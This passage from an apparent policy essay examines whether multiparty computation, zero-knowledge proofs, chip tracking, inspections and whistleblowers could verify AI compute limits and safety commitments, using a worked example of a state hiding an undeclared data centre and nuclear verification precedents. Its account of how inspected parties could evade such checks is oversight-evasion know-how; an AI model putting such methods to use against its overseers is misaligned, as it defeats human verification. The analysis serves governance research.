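Chiesa and colleagues showed that the problem can be avoided if the outside source signs its answers. The biologist would judge each of the model's answers and sign the judgement. The developer could then prove in zero knowledge that it has the required number of answers with valid signatures and passing marks. The checker could verify the proof quickly without seeing the answers. For digital sources, trusted hardware could do the signing. The method needs only standard cryptography, but the researchers only proved that it works and did not build it.

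The checker has to trust the biologist to sign only honest judgements and to keep the signing key safe, just as someone relying on an employer's payroll figure signed by a tax office has to trust the tax office. The biologist also sees the confidential answers. If a developer and a checker could agree on such a person, they would already have much of the trusted third party that cryptography is supposed to replace, although this one would see only the answers and not the weights.

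## Whether the conditions hold when the inspected party may be hostile

Most participants in the lasting deployments wanted a correct result, so those deployments rarely had to deal with a determined liar. An AI developer under inspection may want a wrong result. How well MPC would work then depends on who is checking whom, because a government can search the offices of a company under a domestic rule but cannot search those of a rival state under a treaty.

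### Who wants a true result, and what a lie costs

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on the developer of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so a company slightly above this threshold has a reason to report a figure slightly below it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on self-reported figures and had no independent technical way to check them. A company far below the threshold has no reason to misreport and may welcome a check, so a voluntary system would mostly attract such companies.

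A government can fine a company that lies, seize its records and question its staff. These powers discourage false inputs, but, as in Massachusetts, a regulator that can demand the records has little need for MPC unless companies convince lawmakers that the regulator would leak them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper written mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, points out that a state that limits its own AI development while its rival cheats could fall behind strategically. Each state in a treaty therefore has a reason to want a system that checks its rival, but it may also have a reason to deceive that system about its own development.

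No court can search a state's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as inspectors do in nuclear non-proliferation. The other state could then leave the agreement, restrict trade or resume its own training. But these penalties would apply only after someone discovers the lie, and a government might accept them in exchange for a year's lead in AI.

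### Rivals make good computing parties

Hostility makes it easier to find independent organisations to run the servers. If two rival states each run one, neither can read the data alone, and they have little reason to combine their shares. Each can also build its server from parts it trusts. With a secure enclave, both states would have to trust the maker of the processor, and the leading makers of AI chips are American.

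The protocol would need malicious security, meaning protection against parties that deviate from it, which the beet auction and the Boston wage study did not have. Either state could still stop the computation, perhaps after seeing the result before the other does, so the two states would have to specify in their agreement how to interpret an unexplained stop.

For a domestic rule, the company and the regulator could each run one server. An independent nonprofit could replace the regulator if the company feared leaks. An auditor that depends on the company's fees would be a weaker choice.

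Independent servers do not help much, however, if one party supplies all the data. A state that owns three data centres can add up their figures itself and announce the total. Doing the addition on two servers proves only that the addition is correct, which was not in doubt. MPC becomes useful when the secrets belong to different parties, for example when chip makers hold sales records and a state holds lists of the chips at its sites.

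### A small output answers a narrow question

A total for two states would reveal each one's computing power to the other. They could instead have the servers compute a single yes or no: whether both figures are below the limit. That takes two comparisons of hidden numbers and one logical operation, a much smaller calculation than the Danish auction's. If the answer is no, a state that has kept to the limit knows that the other has not. The states could agree on this output in advance.

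Other safety questions do not have such short answers. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model is not enough. Some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, before its release. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor who works inside the company. But it is right that a score or a total cannot show how a company responds to a warning.

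Evaluators also need to follow up on what they find, so they can't choose all their questions in advance. MPC is much better suited to checking an agreed limit on computing power than to inspecting a company's safety in general.

The remaining conditions are easier to meet. Each government can have its own cryptographers examine the protocol, so fewer lay participants need convincing than in Boston. A treaty or statute could give the exchange a legal basis, but legislators would have to agree to reveal even a yes-or-no answer about a programme they might consider secret.

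### Three true figures and a missing site

Suppose a treaty limits each state to 50 million chip-hours of AI training in 90 days, where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. All the chips are of the same type. One state has four data centres but declares only three.

| Site | Declared to the other state | Chips | Chip-hours used, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 10,000 | 18 |
| B | Yes | 8,000 | 14 |
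| C | Yes | 6,000 | 11 |
| D | No | 9,000 | 17 |

The operators of A, B and C split their figures into shares, and the servers use them to compute a total of 43 million. The figures are true, the servers follow the protocol, and every authentication tag matches. The other state concludes that its rival has stayed below 50 million, but the real total is 60 million, including 17 million outside A, B and C.

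Malicious security, input limits and signed figures cannot prevent this, because all three figures are true, nobody has broken the protocol, and an honest intermediary would also have announced 43 million.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Checkers must confirm that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether at known data centres or hidden ones. Adding the three figures under MPC helps only with the first task, and only if something else shows that the figures are true.

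### Tying the figures to chips, cables and people

The best answer to this objection is that a checker can compare the state's inputs and list of sites with other evidence. Chips come from factories, use electricity, exchange data and need staff, and each of these leaves evidence the state does not fully control.

Suppose chip makers give every chip an identity and sign a record of each sale. Their records show they sold 33,000 chips to buyers in this state, but the state lists only 24,000 at its three declared sites. It has to account for the other 9,000. If it claims they are in storage, inspectors can ask to see them. If it falsely lists them at site A, almost half of the 19,000 chips listed there will be missing, and an inspector who asks to see 20 of them at random will almost certainly notice.

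The checker could make this comparison using private set intersection, a form of MPC, to learn how many sold chips appear on no declared list while the makers' customers and the chips' locations stay secret. The count would be only as complete as the sales records, which would omit chips made in the state's own factories and probably smuggled chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the American chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. American sales records would therefore cover a shrinking share of China's chips.

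*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. These may be hard to detect, and newer training methods can spread one job over many small sites. The chip supply chain is easier to watch because only a few companies can make advanced chips.

Checkers also need to know whether the declared sites are doing more computation than their operators report. The 24,000 declared chips could provide 51.8 million chip-hours if they ran non-stop for 90 days, and the operators report 43 million. If the chips secretly worked through the remaining 8.8 million, the state would exceed its limit even without site D. The checkers therefore need evidence that at least 1.8 million of those hours were idle or went to permitted work. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting,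 which aims to show that too few unexplained hours remain for a violation.

Several other measures could provide such evidence:

- **Network monitoring.** A device on the cables between chips records the data they exchange, and a secure computer checks whether this traffic fits the declared work.
- **Early commitments.** During training, the operator publishes hashes of its logs and of intermediate versions of the model. It does not yet know which parts the checker will examine, and it cannot change them later without the hashes showing it.
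- **Random recomputation.** The checker picks pieces of a declared job and runs them again. If 5% of the pieces are false, checking 60 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one.
- **Inspections.** Inspectors count the chips, check the monitoring devices and install cameras.

The recomputation must run on machines that both sides trust not to leak the model, a requirement that Scher and Thiergart considered hard to meet. None of these four measures would find site D unless that site exchanged data with a declared site or somebody told the inspectors where to look.

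The people who work at site D could tell them. Suppose 200 people know what the site is for, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If their decisions are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will report it. In practice, a state would choose loyal staff, watch them and punish informers, so the real chance could be much lower. For this reason, Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are, although they discuss ways to protect informers from their own state.

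Together, these measures would make the false conclusion much harder to sustain. Once chip records, inspectors and recomputation have established the inputs, the other state already has most of the confidence in the total that MPC was meant to provide. MPC can still keep individual figures secret while the servers add them up.

### Six layers and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues organised such measures into six layers. They drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and limited their study to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They believe that each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, and that a state would therefore have to defeat all six to cheat safely. Ansari rated 20 hardware measures on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, or speculative. Some of these ratings correspond to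 one of the six layers.

| Layer | Baker and colleagues' view | Ansari's rating of the closest measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Very detailed evidence, but serious security problems to solve | Counting operations on the chip, and proving a workload with an enclave, require research |
| Devices that monitor data between chips | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware | Requires research |
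| Power meters and other sensors, with recomputation | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain | Rough power monitoring is deployable; proof of training requires research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Close to ready, effectiveness unclear | Not rated |
| Interviews with staff | Simple and precedented, effectiveness unclear | Not rated |
| National intelligence | Precedented and possible without the other state's consent, effectiveness unclear | Not rated |

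Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three layers until research makes substantial progress, but that the last three could give some assurance soon. Scher and Thiergart similarly wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they examined needed years of research. They were more optimistic about physical access, which can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras immediately if the states let them in.

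Scher and Thiergart's claim that verification is probably feasible even on short notice depends on their assumption that governments strongly want an agreement. They also proposed limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, which requires little communication with the outside, but could not efficiently join a larger training run. They thought small changes to existing technology would probably be enough. Ansari was more cautious, rating limits built into the chips as speculative and external limits on the size of a cluster as near-term.

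Ansari also found that the measures most useful for a treaty were mostly the least mature. A domestic regulator can start with cloud companies' billing records, identity checks on customers, and software that recognises AI training from its power and network use. In cooperative tests, such software identified training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work. Of the measures Ansari considered central to a treaty, physical inspection is ready now, but counting operations on the chip, proving how a developer trained a model, and remote off-switches still need research.

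One of Ansari's 20 measures is multiparty cryptographic control, under which a large training run could start only if several governments approved it with a digital signature. Cryptocurrency companies similarly split the key that authorises payments. Ansari's measure controls permission to train and does not compute on secret data, so it can't be used to check a declaration. Ansari rated it speculative because nobody had built a prototype or settled what should happen if one government fails to respond.

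Hardware measures also face a deadline. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip measures would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough. If work started in 2026, they would therefore be widespread enough between about 2031 and 2034. Governments can require such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, which Ansari expects to stop being the case between about 2032 and 2036.

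The threat also depends on whether the opponent is a company or a state. Ansari expects companies to look mainly for weaknesses in software and reporting, against which existing protections could work in principle. States can physically alter chips, but altering thousands of them one by one is impractical. A flaw that a state introduced during design or manufacture would be more dangerous, because it would affect every chip. Ansari concludes that the hardware does not need to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find. Inspectors would again need to be let in to look for that evidence.

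These readiness judgments are rough. Baker and colleagues outlined a solution to every problem they had identified, but many of the technologies have not been built or tested, and their paper had not yet been formally peer reviewed. Ansari was the only person rating the measures and relied on published literature that included earlier work by Baker and Kulp, so the agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation. All three studies are more convincing about what is missing than about how well the finished systems would work.

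### What nuclear inspectors can check without seeing

Nuclear arms control offers experience with parties that expect each other to cheat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares states' accounts of their nuclear material with the results of inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Ansari considers this system the closest model for a treaty on AI chips, but points out that border detectors can find nuclear material by its radiation, which chips don't emit. A trained model is also easier to copy than a bomb.

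Physicists and cryptographers have tried to let inspectors verify nuclear warheads without learning how they work. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published such a test in *Nature*, meant for a treaty under which states dismantle warheads. Because the host state could present a fake and keep the real warhead, inspectors compare the object with a warhead they accept as genuine, such as one they chose from a deployed missile.

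The host sends a beam of neutrons through each object, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that get through. The counts would reveal the design, so the host first gives each detector a secret starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total, 1,000 in this example.

| Detector | Secret starting count | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
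|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,150 |
| 2 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 420 | 920 |

The inspectors see only the totals. If every detector reads 1,000, they learn that the object matches the genuine warhead and nothing else about it. The host could choose starting counts that suit a fake, so it must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes behind which object. A host that adapted one set to the fake would have an even chance of getting caught, and after ten rounds its chance of escaping would be about one in a thousand.

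The 2014 work used computer simulations. Two years later, Glaser, Goldston and two colleagues demonstrated the method in a laboratory on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. There is no public sign that inspectors have used it on a real warhead or that any treaty has adopted it. The method also requires extensive physical access, because inspectors have to be near the warheads, control the choice of detectors and establish that the reference warhead is genuine. Even then, the test cannot show whether the host has hidden other warheads elsewhere.

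In 2019, Sébastien Philippe, Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a cryptographic escrow for nuclear declarations, using North Korea as their example. A state may refuse to hand over a complete list of its nuclear sites because an enemy could use it to choose bombing targets. Under their scheme, the state writes the full list at the start but gives the other side only a commitment to it.

The state combines each entry in a list of eight sites with a long random number, so that nobody can guess the entry from its hash, and hashes the result. It then hashes the eight hashes in pairs to get four, then two, then one, and hands over the last. To open a single entry later, it reveals that entry, its random number and three of the other hashes. Inspectors recompute the final hash from these and visit the site, while the other seven entries stay secret. The state opens more entries as negotiations progress.

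The escrow would make hiding site D riskier. If the other state found D, it could demand that its rival open the entry for that site. The rival could not add an entry afterwards without changing the final hash, so the discovery would prove that the declaration was incomplete. But somebody would still have to find the site. The escrow also relies on inspectors visiting each declared location, and there is no public sign that any state has used it.

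MPC could add a step to this scheme in which the other state privately compares its list of suspected sites with the committed list. It would learn which of those sites were not declared, without revealing which places it was watching. But it could also uncover the secret list by putting every large building in the country on its own list, much as an advertiser can probe a shop's customer list with invented entries. The states would therefore have to agree on a maximum number of entries.

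### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China were still far from an agreement of this kind in late 2026. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither step requires one state to check what the other tells it.

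Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen later in November. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also said that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards for AI but had not discussed definitions, according to the Romanian news article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

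An MPC protocol needs a function that the parties agree on, and the two governments had not agreed on a rule that could be turned into one. Checking human control would also be much harder than checking computing power, because there is no quantity to add up that shows whether an officer really made a decision. Trump's stated opposition to any "globalist regulation" of the technology makes an international inspectorate unlikely for now.

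American companies have gone further, though mostly through promises. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to give it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Unless it does, a company that misleads its auditor risks its reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit under other laws, but not a penalty under the accord.

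On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. Because each company hires its own auditor, the auditor's independence will depend on the terms of the contract.

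Some companies have also given outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that the researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

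OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the arrangement fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, whose terms are less demanding than Altman's pledge.

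Embedded evaluators are the kind of trusted third party that MPC is meant to replace. Anthropic said it could not publish some information relevant to its safety work, such as information about computing power and training, because it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Instead, it showed this information to people it trusted, under agreed rules about publication. Those people can ask new questions and notice things nobody thought to declare, but a state is much less likely to give a rival's inspectors laptops and office space.

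The accord, the evaluators' agreements and the US-China dialogue do not appear to provide for MPC, zero-knowledge proofs or secure enclaves. Their announced terms rely on auditors, staff access, board reviews and an alert channel. The nearest practical example, the enclave evaluation of Google DeepMind's Gemini model, took place outside all three.
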